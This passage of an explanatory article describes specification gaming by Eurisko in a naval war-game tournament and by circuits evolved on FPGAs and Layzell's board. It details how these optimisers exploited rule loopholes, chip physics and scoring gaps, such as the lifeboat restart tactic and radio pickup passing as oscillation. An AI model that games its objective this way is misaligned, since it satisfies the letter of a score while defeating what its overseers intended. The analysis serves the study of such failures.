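Gladwell quotes Lenat recalling that the 1981 ships had powerful weapons but "absolutely no defense and no mobility". The claim about defence contradicts both the list and Lenat's paper, written within two years of the tournament. Lenat may have merged the slow, armoured fleet of 1981 with its successor, which was fast and unarmoured.

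### How the loopholes worked

Outnumbering big ships with small ones might make sense in a real navy, but other features of the fleet made sense only under the game's rules.

When a hit struck a ship's crew, their number fell to the largest power of ten below the current figure, so a crew of 370 became 100 and a crew of 82 became 10. Lenat writes that Eurisko therefore designed ships that needed 99 people and gave them 101. The first hit left 100 aboard, one more than the ship needed, whereas a ship that started with 99 or 100 would have been left with 10. The trick worked only once per ship, since a second hit would cut the 100 to 10. No ship in the published list has a crew of 101, although the list omits the figure for the Cisors. The main ships carried 131, which would also have fallen to 100, so Lenat's numbers may come from a different design or may simplify the real one.

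Most of the ships also had a single laser, useless for attack, among their 50 or so groups of weapons. Hans Rancke-Madsen, one of the players on the 1995 mailing list, suspected that such weapons served as armour, because the defender chose which system of a given kind a hit destroyed and could sacrifice the laser to keep the missile launchers. Lenat also says the laser was there to absorb damage.

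The fleet met the requirement to jump between stars by using drop tanks, external fuel tanks that a ship can jettison. Kenneth Hagler, another player on the list, noticed that no ship in the fleet could jump without them. An enemy could shoot off the tanks, withdraw and wait about a month for the fleet to run out of fuel. That would have been a fatal weakness in a long campaign but did not matter in a tournament battle. In the discussion that Pete began, one player argues that the fleet should never have qualified, and another replies that the rules required it to be able to arrive but not to leave.

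One loophole emerged by accident in the simulations, when an otherwise awful fleet included a small, unarmed and extremely agile ship, which Lenat called a lifeboat. After the rest of the fleet had gone, the enemy fired at the lifeboat round after round and could not hit it. Eurisko then made it a rule to include such a ship, and another rule led it to look for a way to destroy one. It found a slow, unarmoured ship with the largest possible computer and a single enormous accelerator weapon, whose broad beam glanced off armoured ships but was easy to aim.

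Lenat didn't need either kind of ship until the final, when his opponent's fleet was also slow and heavily armoured. The rules allowed him to leave one lifeboat in the front line, withdraw everything else for repairs and then start the battle again. He told his opponent that he would do this whenever he was losing.

In a simplified version of the threat, each fresh start gives either side an even chance of pulling ahead, and repairs undo all the damage. Lenat's chance of having been ahead at least once is then 1/2 after one attempt, 3/4 after two and 31/32 after five. The opponent cannot profit from his own good starts, because Lenat breaks off the battle whenever he falls behind. In practice sunk ships would not come back, but with heavy armour many ships would be damaged without sinking. The opponent did some calculations and surrendered.

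The finalist may have given up too soon. A player in another thread, *Trillion Credit Squadron, the 1981 tournament!*, calculated that every ship in Eurisko's own fleet could hit a Wasp, the class that filled the lifeboat's role. If the finalist's ships were similar, they may have been able to hit one too. Lenat claimed only that no "reasonable" enemy ship could hit the lifeboat, and says this opponent had nothing suited to killing one. Nobody fired, so the battle didn't test either view.

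### New rules, and a second win

The organisers changed the rules for 1982 to remove the features that Eurisko had exploited. For instance, they banned repairs during a battle, which made the lifeboat almost useless. Lenat told Johnson that the final rules appeared only a week or so before the tournament, too late for the program to start from scratch. But many of its general lessons still held. One of them, a preference for nearly extreme designs, quickly led to a ship with practically no defence, and most of the new fleet consisted of very fast, unarmoured ships. The fleet still had no large guns, although they had become much cheaper. Lenat won again, and the last opponent again resigned without firing.

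Gladwell writes that a fleet's agility now counted towards success, and that Eurisko responded by having damaged ships sink themselves. If a fleet's agility is that of its slowest ship, or the average of all its ships, losing a slow ship raises it. For example, if damage reduces one ship's agility from 6 to 2 while the others stay at 6, the slowest-ship rule lowers the fleet's agility to 2. It returns to 6 once the damaged ship sinks.

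The scuttling is the most quoted detail of the 1982 win and one of the least certain. Lenat's paper does not mention it, and a player in the discussion Pete started points out that no published rule covers it. Pete suspects a referee's decision on the day. Neither he nor Hobby Pages, in the wargaming blog post *Note to Self* (2025), could find a list of the 1982 fleet.

### Whose aim did the fleets miss?

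Lenat described the discoveries as "synergistic loopholes rather than genuine naval insights" but considered the fleets a success, because his goal was to win the tournament. Eurisko's score from the simulated battles closely matched that goal. He also read the results every morning and could have deleted a heuristic that produced absurd ships. H59 had puzzled him until he watched it run, but he understood the lifeboat well enough to explain it to an opponent.

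The publisher meant the rules to produce a plausible war game. Lenat says that most players borrowed ideas that work in real warfare, and that this gave them the kind of fleets the publisher expected. The players' common sense therefore filled gaps in the rulebook, and the gaps did little harm while everyone shared it. Eurisko had no common sense about ships, and its fleets satisfied the written rules but not the publisher's aim. This makes them an example of specification gaming if the rulebook is the specification.

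There is a good case against calling it that, because a tournament invites players to look for every legal advantage, and the organisers had little reason to object when one entrant looked harder than the rest. The runner-up in 1981 had a similar but less extreme fleet, and Hobby Pages suggests that it too would have beaten all the conventional entries. Pete defends the mass of small ships as within both the letter and the spirit of the rules, but thinks the referee should have disallowed the lifeboat tactic and made the two finalists fight. That distinction seems sensible, because the swarm won by a principle that applies outside the game, even if cheap asteroids and free missiles exaggerated its advantage, while the lifeboat tactic depended on one side being able to restart the battle whenever it liked.

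In *How David Beats Goliath*, a response to the magazine article of the same name, the game designer Koster sees the case as a lesson in how to set up a system of rules. The organisers could close individual loopholes, and they planned to ban drop tanks from July 1983. In his paper published that year, Lenat looked forward to redesigning the fleet. But the organisers told him they would stop holding the tournament if he entered and won again, and he withdrew.

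Lenat told Gladwell that the organisers had complained that victories by "weird computer-designed fleets" were not in the spirit of the event. If so, they wanted human designers as well as plausible ships, and no change to the rules on armour or repairs would have ensured that people designed the fleets. On the mailing list, a player named Derek Wildstar wondered whether the organisers would have barred a person who had won two years running with his own designs.

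## Thompson's tone-detecting circuit, evolved on a real chip

In the mid-1990s Adrian Thompson, a researcher at the University of Sussex, used a genetic algorithm to evolve a circuit that could tell a low tone from a high one on a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip made up of a grid of small logic cells. Bits loaded into the chip's memory set what each cell does and how it connects to its neighbours, so one chip can implement a vast number of different circuits. Thompson tested every candidate on the chip itself instead of in a simulation, an approach called intrinsic evolution. The resulting circuit used 32 cells and no clock, and relied partly on electrical effects that designers normally try to suppress. Eurisko's fleets had exploited gaps in a written rulebook, whereas Thompson deliberately left his circuits free of any rules beyond the physics of the silicon.

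### The case for dropping the designer's rules

A logic gate is a small group of transistors whose voltage can vary continuously, but it amplifies so strongly that its output is usually fully high or fully low. Engineers treat those two states as 1 and 0. In *On Evolvable Hardware*, Gordon and Bentley describe this simplification as shrinking the problem, since designers who assume perfect gates have far fewer possibilities to consider.

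The simplification works only in circuits that follow certain rules. For instance, a gate's output may feed back to its own input only at set moments, usually the ticks of a clock, so that every gate has time to settle first. Designers also divide a circuit into parts that affect one another in a few simple ways. Without such rules, they would have to solve equations for every piece of metal and silicon on the chip at once.

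In *Evolving Electronic Robot Controllers that Exploit Hardware Resources* (1995), Thompson argued that evolution can do without the rules that keep a designer's theory of a circuit accurate, because a genetic algorithm measures what a circuit does and needs no theory of why. Imposing the rules on evolution would exclude most of the circuits the chip could form, possibly including the best ones. He suggested that evolved circuits might use stray pulses, interference between neighbouring wires, and even a defect in the silicon.

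Thompson's early evidence came from a robot with two wheels and two sonars. He fed the raw sonar signals into a small memory chip whose outputs drove the motors. A conventional controller would have had separate parts to time the echoes, choose a response and drive the motors. A genetic algorithm chose the contents of the memory, the speed of the clock and which signals the clock controlled. During evolution the wheels spun in the air while a computer worked out where the robot would have gone and supplied artificial echoes. After 35 generations the controller also kept the robot away from the walls of a real arena. It used 32 bits of memory and three one-bit stores, not counting the parts that generated the clock signal.

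Thompson and his Sussex colleague Paul Layzell later granted that keeping the rules leaves a smaller space to search, full of circuits that engineers know how to analyse, and that some of those circuits are sure to work. But they argued that evolution proceeds by small changes, and that the kind of circuits people design from the top down may be hard to improve that way. Argument can't settle which consideration matters more, and the answer probably varies from one task to another.

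### Two tones and a hundred cells

*An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* (1996) describes the tone experiment, for which Thompson chose a task that is easy with the right parts but seemed nearly impossible without them. The input was a square wave, a voltage that switches between high and low, at either 1 kHz or 10 kHz. The output was supposed to hold steady at +5 volts for one tone and 0 volts for the other. Such a circuit could decode binary data sent down a telephone line as two tones, but Thompson meant the task as a first step towards signal processing rather than a product.

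Thompson gave the circuit no clock, which it could have used to count the ticks between one rise of the input and the next. It also had no resistor and capacitor, whose charging time it could have compared with the input. The only parts available were 100 cells, each of which responds in less than 5 nanoseconds, while one cycle of the input lasts 100,000 nanoseconds at 10 kHz and 1,000,000 at 1 kHz. A signal passing through all 100 cells in a row would come out within about 500 nanoseconds, but even in the faster tone the input stays high for 100 times as long. The circuit therefore needed some slower process, and nobody had designed one into the chip. Thompson writes that many people thought the task could not be done.

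The chip was a test version of the Xilinx XC6216, which has a 64-by-64 grid of cells. Thompson used a 10-by-10 corner and fixed the positions of the input and output in advance. Each cell could exchange signals with the four cells next to it. It could also pass a signal straight across itself in one direction while sending the result of its own logic in another. No setting of the bits could damage the chip, so the search program could load any string without checking it first.

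The genotype used 18 bits to describe each of the 100 cells, or 1,800 bits in total. The run tested about 250,000 of the more than 10^541 possible genotypes.

The algorithm was fairly ordinary. It began with 50 random strings. In each generation it copied the best string unchanged and filled the other 49 places with the offspring of parents it chose by rank, so the best string had on average twice as many offspring as the middle one. It applied crossover with a probability of 0.7 and flipped an average of 2.7 bits in each new string.

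### How the scorer worked

Before each test, the equipment reset the chip to clear out anything left over from the previous candidate. It then loaded the new string and played ten tones of half a second each, five at 1 kHz and five at 10 kHz, in a random order and without gaps. During each tone an integrator, a circuit that adds up voltage over time, recorded how high the output had been on the whole. The computer combined the ten readings in this formula:

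fitness = 1/10 × | k₁ × (sum of the readings for the 1 kHz tones) − k₂ × (sum of the readings for the 10 kHz tones) |

The subtraction rewards a circuit for treating the tones differently. The vertical bars remove the sign, so a circuit could output high for either tone as long as it output low for the other. Thompson thought it was generally good to accept as many kinds of solution as possible, because that makes one easier to find.

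Thompson chose the constants, k₁ = 1/30,730.746 and k₂ = 1/30,527.973, by experiment so that a circuit that merely connected its input to its output would score zero. The denominators are presumably the readings that such a circuit gave for the two tones. A copied square wave is high half the time, so an output that stayed high throughout would give a reading about twice as large. On that basis, the score is roughly the difference between the share of the time the output is high during one tone and the share during the other.

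| Output during 1 kHz | Output during 10 kHz | Approximate score |
|---|---|---|
| Copy of the input | Copy of the input | 0 |
| Steady +5 V | Copy of the input | 0.5 |
| Steady +5 V | Steady 0 V | 1 |
| Steady 0 V | Steady +5 V | 1 |

The constants differ by less than 1%, but the run depended on that difference. The integrator gave slightly different readings for the two square waves even when the circuit did nothing to them. When Thompson set both constants to 1, a plain connection from input to output therefore earned a few points, about a third of one percent of the maximum by the published figures. The search got stuck there, because small changes to such a circuit lowered its score and selection discarded them. The plain connection scored too little to count as specification gaming, but its points came from a quirk of the scorer, which Thompson had to find and remove before anything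 better could evolve.

The repair may have had a small, harmless side effect. Under the formula, a steady +5 volts during every tone scores about 0.007 instead of zero, because the same reading is multiplied by two slightly different constants. The best circuit in the initial random population did produce a constant +5 volts. Thompson attributed its slightly positive score to noise, but the constants could have contributed.

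In earlier experiments, which failed, the scorer had checked only whether the output was above or below the threshold between 0 and 1. A circuit that shifted its average voltage slightly in the right direction would not have scored higher, whereas the integrator registered even a slight shift.

### From a plain copy to a clean answer

An oscilloscope, which draws a voltage as a moving line on a screen, stayed connected to the output throughout and showed the signal from the best circuit in the population at each stage.

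| Generation | Output during 1 kHz | Output during 10 kHz |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Steady +5 V | Steady +5 V |
| 220 | Copy of the input, with a fast ripple | Copy of the input, with a fast ripple |
| 650 | High, with occasional drops | Roughly a copy of the input |
| 1,100 | Almost steady +5 V | Roughly a copy of the input |
| 1,400 | Mostly high, with strange waveforms | Mostly low, with strange waveforms |
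| 2,800 | Low | High, with rapid glitches |
| 3,500 | Steady 0 V | Steady +5 V, apart from rare spikes |
| 4,100 | Steady 0 V | Steady +5 V |

At generation 220, the best circuit did little more than copy its input to its output, so it could have earned points only from small distortions that differed between the tones. Its cells had already stopped behaving like logic gates: the output carried a ripple faster than the gates can switch between 0 and 1, which made the voltage wobble just below its normal high level.

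By generation 1,100 the circuit responded almost perfectly to one tone but still copied the other, a combination worth about half the maximum score. Improving its response to the first tone would have gained almost nothing. By generation 1,400 untidy circuits that got both tones mostly right had replaced this neat behaviour. This was consistent with the score, since an output that is high for 85% of one tone and 15% of the other earns about 0.7, however odd it looks. Thompson writes that the waveforms at generation 2,550 "would seem utterly absurd to a digital designer".

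Some time before generation 2,800, the output reversed, becoming low for 1 kHz and high for 10 kHz. This did not affect the score. The last rare spikes disappeared at around generation 4,100, and Thompson continued the run to generation 5,000 but saw no further change. The final circuit switched cleanly between 0 and +5 volts, with no delay that he could see.

Thompson says the whole experiment took two to three weeks, which agrees with his other figures. Testing 50 candidates in each of 5,000 generations, at 5 seconds each, takes 1,250,000 seconds, or about 14.5 days, and the program also spent some time saving data. He was busy with another project meanwhile and says the run took up none of his time. Designing the scorer clearly did take time, and he remarks that finding a suitable way to evaluate candidates can be a substantial task.

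The strings in Thompson's population had become very similar before their scores began to rise, which surprised some specialists. Two random strings of 1,800 bits differ in about 900 places, and the usual view was that a genetic algorithm needs this variety to make progress. The result fitted a theory by Inman Harvey, another Sussex researcher, that a population keeps improving through mutation after it has converged on one "species". Thompson had used this theory, with some trial and error, to choose the mutation rate.

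### Cells that mattered without being connected

The final circuit was full of tangled feedback loops and had no obvious parts. Thompson began by tracing every route by which a signal could reach the output. He then removed from his diagram every cell and wire that was not on one of these routes, which left about half the circuit.

He then looked for cells that were connected but did nothing useful. A program picked a cell at random and clamped it, fixing its output at 0 or 1. If the circuit performed worse, the program released the cell; otherwise it left the cell clamped and tried another. Some cells in the top-left corner had such slight effects that the program clamped them one after another without detecting a loss, until their combined effect was clear. Thompson checked these cells by watching the oscilloscope himself for several minutes at a time, looking for occasional spikes.

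This left a working core of 32 cells, including some that his first diagram had left out. These cells, which he shaded grey in his drawings, had no route to the output, yet clamping them made the circuit worse. For most of them the damage was slight, such as a few unwanted pulses or a short delay when the tone changed. But the circuit performed very badly when Thompson clamped the logic of one grey cell, even though that cell's own output led nowhere. Two working connections passed across it on their way to other cells, and he had left those alone. Damn Interesting's *On the Origin of Circuits*, a popular retelling, gives the core as 37 cells and describes every unconnected cell as essential.

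In 1996 Thompson guessed that the grey cells affected their immediate neighbours through the shared power supply or electromagnetic coupling, in which a changing current in one wire induces a voltage in another. Designers take care to prevent both so that they can assume a gate responds only to its inputs.

Chips of this type are awkward to investigate because test equipment cannot reach most of the circuit. In *The 'Evolvable Motherboard'*, Layzell (1998) gave this as one reason for building a different platform for such experiments.

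### How the circuit measured time

By 1999 Thompson and Layzell had worked out much of the mechanism. They redrew the core as a diagram of ordinary logic gates, knowing that its loops broke the rules that make such a diagram reliable. The diagram still described the circuit well during the half of each cycle when the input was high. An OR gate with a 1 on one input outputs 1 regardless of its other input, and a high input to the circuit set off a chain of such effects that blocked the loops. According to the diagram, the loops would stop within about 20 nanoseconds of the input going high, and their gates would hold fixed values.

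Thompson and Layzell tried single pulses in place of continuous tones. A short pulse, like those in the 10 kHz wave, sent the output high, and a long one sent it low again. The output changed only after the input fell, within 200 nanoseconds of the end of the pulse. So the circuit was responding to how long its input had been high, which was about 50 microseconds for the 10 kHz tone and 500 for the 1 kHz tone, even though nothing in the circuit seemed to be happening during that time.

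They found this hard to believe and tried to disprove it in several ways. The chip's power consumption fell to its resting level during a pulse, as it would if no gate were switching. They routed internal signals to the chip's pins one at a time. This sometimes stopped the circuit from working, but they observed at least one signal from every loop while the circuit still told the pulses apart, and saw no activity. They also built a detector from two spare cells to check for pulses circulating inside the chip that were too brief to show up at a pin, and it detected none.

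A computer simulation of the gates never reproduced the behaviour, whatever delays and stray capacitances it included. A copy built from separate small chips also failed to reproduce it. These failures suggested that the memory of the pulse lay in the FPGA's silicon rather than in the pattern of its connections.

Evidence from earlier in the run supported the same conclusion. Thompson and Layzell examined the first circuit that had responded to frequency. After each pulse, it oscillated at one of two speeds depending on the pulse's length, while its immediate ancestor always oscillated at the slower speed. The two circuits had identical logic on paper and differed only in details that should have had no effect, such as the source of a signal that a cell did not use.

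The final circuit worked on the same principle. When the input fell, the loops in one part began to oscillate, and their pattern over roughly the first 100 nanoseconds depended on the length of the pulse. The remaining parts converted this difference into a steady output. Thompson and Layzell understood the conversion well enough to simulate it, but they couldn't identify what had preserved the information about the pulse's length while the circuit was static. They excluded heating and several other explanations, and guessed that some stray capacitance slowly gained or lost charge during the pulse, which would have worked like a crude version of the resistor and capacitor that Thompson had withheld.

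The grey cells seem to have influenced the circuit by finely adjusting signal delays. They all lay next to or along the wires that carried signals out of the oscillating part, and the timing of those signals was critical. Varying the delays in the simulation had much the same effect as clamping the cells. But the simulation leaves out the circuit's central mechanism, so it can't be strong evidence about the rest of the circuit.

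Thompson and Layzell also asked whether the circuit would keep working over long periods. The genetic algorithm tested each candidate on the tones for only 5 seconds, which would not weed out circuits with feedback that run normally for a long time and then abruptly change their behaviour. In this circuit, however, every high half-cycle of the input forced the gates back into the same fixed state, so a fault had little opportunity to build up. They judged a sudden failure of this kind very unlikely.

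### A light bulb, an open window and a new position

The circuit evolved using two frequencies, but Thompson also tested it on others from 0.625 kHz to 31.25 kHz. At 31.2 °C, a typical temperature for the chip during the run, the output was a steady 0 volts below 1.6 kHz and a steady +5 volts above 4.5 kHz. In between, it flickered between the two voltages and spent more time high as the frequency rose. Both tones used in evolution lay well outside this middle range, so the circuit had a margin for error that the score did not require.

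Changing the temperature moved the band. Thompson heated the chip to 43.0 °C with a nearby 60-watt bulb, and the output for the 10 kHz tone began to drop briefly to 0 volts. To cool it he opened the laboratory windows on a breezy evening, and at 23.5 °C the output for the 1 kHz tone occasionally jumped to +5 volts. In both cases the circuit still gave the right answer most of the time. One would expect the shift, because the circuit's timing depended only on its own components, whose resistance, capacitance and delays all change with heat. The chip's temperature had varied by about 5 °C either way during the run, and across that range the circuit worked perfectly; Thompson thought that "no more could reasonably be expected of it".

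Thompson then loaded the final population into a different 10-by-10 area of the same chip. All the cells are identical by design, so a circuit that relied only on their logic would have worked as well as before. The best circuit lost about 7% of its score. Another member of the population came within 0.1% of a perfect score in the new position, and after 100 more generations, or about seven hours of testing, the population again contained a perfect circuit. When he moved this new population back to the original corner, its best circuit did worse, but another performed perfectly.

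The 7% loss shows that the circuit had partly adapted to one patch of silicon. The quick recovery suggests that most of the evolved design would work elsewhere with only retuning. But two areas of one chip share a temperature, a power supply and a manufacturing history, so moving to another chip is a harder test. Thompson and Layzell later reported that the circuit also performed worse on a second chip of the same model.

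### What the score left out

Thompson wanted to know whether evolution could use the physics of a chip directly, and he removed the clock, the outside components and the design rules to let it do so. The circuit's dependence on analogue effects should therefore not count as cheating. The particular means surprised even him, especially the grey cells and the circuit's ability to time a pulse while apparently inactive, but he had hoped for surprises of that general kind.

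The circuit failed to meet the requirement of portability. An FPGA configuration is normally valuable because the same file works on every chip of that model, in a warm room or a cold one. Thompson scored circuits on one corner of one chip in one laboratory, so a circuit that worked only there could still receive full marks. If a manufacturer had used this score to design a product, it would clearly have been a specification failure. Thompson had already warned in 1995 that an evolved circuit might fail on a nominally identical chip, because no two chips are exactly alike.

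Thompson also claimed that the method had a practical advantage, since the circuit used much less silicon than a human designer would need. This is plausible, but the paper includes no human design for comparison, and he admitted that a "genius" might prove him wrong.

### Evolving circuits that travel

Along with his 1995 warning, Thompson suggested several remedies. Engineers could vary the temperature or power supply during evolution, test each candidate on more than one chip, or force evolution to build circuits from repeated blocks, which would have to work in different places on the same chip. Failing these, they could accept that a circuit would need some further evolution on each new chip.

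After the tone experiment, Thompson planned to test each candidate circuit on about ten chips at once. The chips would be the same model but come from different batches, so that they differed as much as possible. Electric heat pumps would hold them at different temperatures, and their supply voltages would also vary. Because the chips would run in parallel, the tests would take no longer than before, and each candidate's score would depend on how well it performed under every condition. Thompson did not promise success, since no set of tests could include every combination of chip, temperature and voltage, but he saw good reason to think that a general solution could be made easier for evolution to reach than a specialised one.

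Thompson returned to the problem of the first circuit's sensitivity in *On the Automatic Design of Robust Electronics Through Artificial Evolution* (1998). He called his apparatus the Evolvatron and used it to expose candidates to a range of controlled conditions, according to *Resurrecting FPGA Intrinsic Analog Evolvable Hardware* (Whitley, Yoder and Carpenter, 2021). Thompson and Layzell (2000) continued this work in *Evolution of Robustness in an Electronics Design*. Open-ended evolution on an FPGA eventually produced a frequency discriminator that tolerated a wide range of temperatures. The first circuit was therefore sensitive because of the conditions in which it had evolved, not because circuits evolved without a designer's rules must be.

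Other researchers preferred the last of his remedies, continued evolution, and saw it as an advantage. Tech Briefs, an engineering magazine, describes a proposal for spacecraft electronics that would have to work below −220 °C or above 470 °C. The system would evolve new connections as conditions changed, so no single circuit would have to work in all of them. Gordon and Bentley mention a more ordinary use in mobile phone filters, whose cheap components vary from one unit to the next. Evolution can adjust each filter until it behaves as intended, and the settings don't need to be portable because each filter gets its own.

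### Repeats on modern chips

Xilinx discontinued the XC6200 series soon after Thompson's experiments. Unusually, the company had published what each of the chips' configuration bits did. Manufacturers later kept this information secret and encrypted their configuration files, partly for security, so researchers could no longer evolve circuits in the same way. Whitley and colleagues blame this for a gap of nearly two decades in such work, though they acknowledge that others in the field gave different reasons, such as slow tests and the difficulty of evolving larger circuits.

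Work presented in 2015 revealed the complete configuration format of the Lattice iCE40, a cheap modern FPGA, and Whitley and colleagues used it to revisit Thompson's experiment. Instead of Thompson's 10-by-10 square of blocks, they had 96 blocks in a 6-by-16 column, and each block could take signals from any of its eight neighbours, though from no more than two at a time. They also switched off most of each block's resources, because using all 864 configuration bits per block would have made the genotype too long to search. Loading a candidate took about 3.5 seconds, so testing was still slow.

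They began by measuring how much supposedly identical chips differ. They designed a simple oscillator by hand, in which a signal travels repeatedly around a ring of blocks, and loaded the same file into four chips. The frequencies ranged from 9.365 to 9.912 MHz, a spread of about 6%. The clock in a conventional circuit would hide such differences, but they affect a circuit that relies on its own delays for timing.

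Next they evolved a circuit to produce pulses at a chosen frequency, a task Thompson had also set. A microcontroller counted how many times the output rose past 2 volts in one second, and the score was 1/|f − n|, where f was the target and n the count. Between about generations 70 and 75, the best score jumped from a quarter of the maximum to the maximum. By the formula, the count went from four pulses away from the target to one.

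On the oscilloscope, the winning circuit's output stayed high and dipped at irregular intervals, and each recovery from a dip counted as a pulse. When the researchers measured it again over time, the frequency was sometimes off by as much as 100 Hz. They wanted an oscillator, which should be regular, but the score depended only on the total number of pulses in a single second. Whitley and colleagues suggest the short test as a possible cause, along with the shape of the scoring formula or the small scale of modern transistors. If the short test is the cause, this is a mild case of specification gaming. Thompson's tone circuit avoided this kind of gaming because his integrator penalised any stray pulse long enough to affect the average.

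On two of three other chips, the circuit produced no measurable output, and on the third it ran at a completely different frequency, around 30 kHz. When the researchers heated the original chip to 62 °C, the frequency rose by several orders of magnitude and then the output fell to 0 volts. It returned to normal as the chip cooled. In a refrigerator at 7 °C, the output appeared only after the chip had warmed up for several minutes.

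These results, from later hardware by a different manufacturer, support Thompson's account of how closely an unconstrained circuit can depend on its chip and surroundings. However, this oscillator was erratic even on the chip where it evolved and may have been unusually easy to upset, which weakens the evidence. When they published in 2021, Whitley and colleagues were still working on repeating the tone experiment itself, and noted that each attempt took far longer than the tasks they had completed.

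## The evolved oscillator that worked as a radio receiver

Paul Layzell, who helped Thompson analyse the tone-detecting circuit, also evolved circuits from individual transistors on a board he had designed himself. In one series of runs he tried to evolve an oscillator, a circuit that generates a steadily repeating signal, and half of the runs succeeded. Some other circuits scored well without oscillating, apparently by amplifying radio waves they picked up from computers in the laboratory. *The Evolved Radio and its Implications for Modelling the Evolution of Novel Sensors* (Bird and Layzell, 2002) describes these circuits and argues that the search had built a new kind of sensor, which no simulation could have done.

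### Ten transistors and 1,500 switches

Layzell's board, which he called the evolvable motherboard, has a triangular 48-by-48 grid of wires and about 1,500 electronic switches that connect the wires to one another. Small cards of components plug into the grid, and the genotype determines which switches are on. A computer can set all the switches in less than a millisecond, and Layzell put the number of possible circuits at 10^420. Researchers can attach measuring instruments to the wires between components, which they can't do inside an FPGA.

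The switches also affect the circuit, because a closed switch behaves like a resistor of about 50 ohms and adds a little capacitance and inductance. In an early test, Layzell started the search from a poor NOT gate, a circuit whose output should be high when its input is low, and vice versa. The best score tripled in 470 generations, although the design stayed essentially the same. Most of the gain came from connecting the transistor to the 0-volt line through several switches in parallel, which lowered the resistance of that connection.

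### A score that rewarded noise

Most oscillators keep time with a capacitor that discharges through a resistor. Lower frequencies need larger component values, and large capacitors are hard to build into a chip, so manufacturers usually add them outside it at extra cost. Layzell wanted a 25 kHz oscillator without capacitors, and he gave the search ten transistors to build it from.

Loops of logic gates tend to oscillate, but a network of transistors does so only if the voltages at each transistor lie in a narrow range, which random wiring almost never achieves. When Layzell rewarded only the frequency and strength of an oscillation, the circuits didn't oscillate, so they all scored the same and selection could not favor any of them. He therefore rewarded the strength of any output, even noise. This was a sensible first step because an oscillator is an amplifier that feeds some of its output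 back to its input.

The equipment took 20 readings of the output, one every 100 microseconds, after giving the circuit 5 milliseconds to settle. The score was:

- a + k × (f_min / f_max) × (f_target − |f_target − f|), if f is above 60 Hz
- a, otherwise

Here, a is the average amplitude, f is the average frequency, and f_min and f_max are the lowest and highest of the 20 frequency readings. The fraction rewards a constant frequency, and the last bracket is largest when f equals the 25 kHz target. A converter turned frequency into voltage, with the target corresponding to 3 volts, so k is 3/25,000 volts per hertz.

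The examples below are invented, and they assume that the score counted amplitude in volts as well.

| Output | Amplitude | Average frequency | f_min / f_max | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | None | None | 0 |
| Faint noise, too weak for the converter | 0.005 V | Reads as 0 | None | 0.005 |
| Amplified noise | 0.03 V | 10 kHz | 0.1 | 0.15 |
| True oscillation, off target | 0.1 V | 20 kHz | 1 | 2.5 |
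| Signal picked up from outside | 0.03 V | 25 kHz | 0.95 | 2.88 |
| True oscillation, on target | 0.1 V | 25 kHz | 1 | 3.1 |

At the start of a run, the amplitude term guides the search from silence to noise and from faint noise to louder noise, but later it has little effect. On these assumptions, a weak signal from outside the circuit scores higher than a real oscillator that is 5 kHz off target. Bird and Layzell attribute the result to the reward given for amplifying noise, and that reward probably did lead the search to sensitive amplifiers. But most of the points for a picked-up signal would have come from the frequency term, which did not depend on where the signal originated.

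Layzell had anticipated one outside signal, the hum of British mains electricity, which alternates at 50 Hz. He set the 60 Hz threshold so that a circuit could not earn frequency points by picking up the hum. He also guarded against aliasing, an error caused by sampling a signal too slowly. At 100,000 samples a second, for example, a 125 kHz wave gives the same readings as a 25 kHz wave. *Evolving oscillators in silico* (1999) reports circuits on FPGAs that met their targets through aliasing, by oscillating at a multiple of the desired frequency. Layzell avoided the problem with a converter that measured frequency in hardware before the computer took any samples. Bird and Layzell call his circuits the first oscillators evolved on real hardware to reach their target frequencies, a claim that presumably depends on excluding the aliased ones.

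### What the oscilloscope showed

Of 20 runs, 10 produced circuits that oscillated within 1% of 25 kHz with an amplitude of at least 100 millivolts. When the researchers connected an oscilloscope to some of the other high-scoring circuits, they saw signals of only 10 to 50 millivolts whose frequency fluctuated rapidly. The 20 readings used for scoring covered 2 milliseconds, or 50 cycles at the target frequency. A radio signal whose frequency held steady for that long could earn a good score even if it changed soon afterwards.

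Computers give off radio signals. In a letter to Science News, a reader recalled that engineers in the 1950s and early 1960s placed a radio beside a computer's processor to listen for faults, and once had a $6 million machine play "Rudolph the Red-nosed Reindeer" for a Christmas party.

A receiver needs an aerial and an input that draws almost no current, since a faint radio wave can supply very little. In Layzell's circuits, the metal tracks of the printed circuit board served as the aerial. They led to an open (off) switch, which had an impedance, or opposition to current, of at least 100 million ohms but still let a minute current through. The genotype recorded no connection at that point, but the circuit worked because of this current.

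The researchers confirmed the high impedance by holding a hand near the board. In many circuits that did not oscillate, the output voltage rose and stayed high until the person moved away or touched something earthed. An electrometer, an instrument for detecting electric charge, responds in the same way. Graham-Rowe (2002), in *Radio emerges from the electronic soup*, adds that the researchers identified one long track as the aerial only after exhaustive testing. Bird told him that a single mutation had probably made the reception possible.

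The evidence that the signals came from the computers is weaker. Bird and Layzell state the source as a fact, but say only that "it seems" some circuits had amplified radio signals. They do not describe switching the computers off to see whether the output disappeared. The hand test shows that the circuits were sensitive to electric fields around the board. This makes the explanation plausible but does not identify the transmitter.

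Bird and Layzell report no change to the score after this discovery. A longer sample would have penalised the wandering frequency, and a minimum amplitude of 100 millivolts, like the one they used to count successes, would have excluded every signal in the range they saw. Neither change would rule out a strong, steady transmission. They could have ruled that out by retesting each circuit inside a metal enclosure that blocks radio waves, where a real oscillator would keep running.

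This is a clearer case of specification gaming than the tone detector, because Layzell wanted the circuit to produce the oscillation itself. In Salon's *When machines breed* (2004), he compares his reaction to the "respect and humor" people feel when a child solves a familiar problem in an original way.

Later descriptions sometimes give the search too much or too little credit. For example, Bird, Layzell and colleagues wrote in *Towards Epistemically Autonomous Robots* (2003) that "the circuits achieved this" when explaining the aerial and the high-impedance input. The journal's editors changed the phrase to "we achieved this to create the evolved radio", which made it sound as if the researchers had designed the receiver. The journal later printed a correction.

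### The oscilloscope, the soldering iron and the switching order

In an experiment before the oscillators, the oscilloscope had become part of a circuit. Layzell was trying to evolve a NOT gate from two transistors, this time starting from random strings. After about 2,000 generations without a useful result, one circuit scored slightly above zero, and 50 generations later its descendants were almost perfect. But the final circuit had no connection to the 0-volt line, so current should not have been able to flow through it.

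The current was leaving through the oscilloscope Layzell was using to watch the output. The oscilloscope's input had a resistance of 10 million ohms, which at the circuit's 2.8 volts would pass less than a third of a microamp. That was enough for the gate to work, and it stopped working when he unplugged the oscilloscope. The oscilloscope had been connected during scoring, so it was part of the test conditions for every candidate. In a further run, with ten transistors and a different way of encoding the switches, the search found a NOT gate that worked without the oscilloscope.

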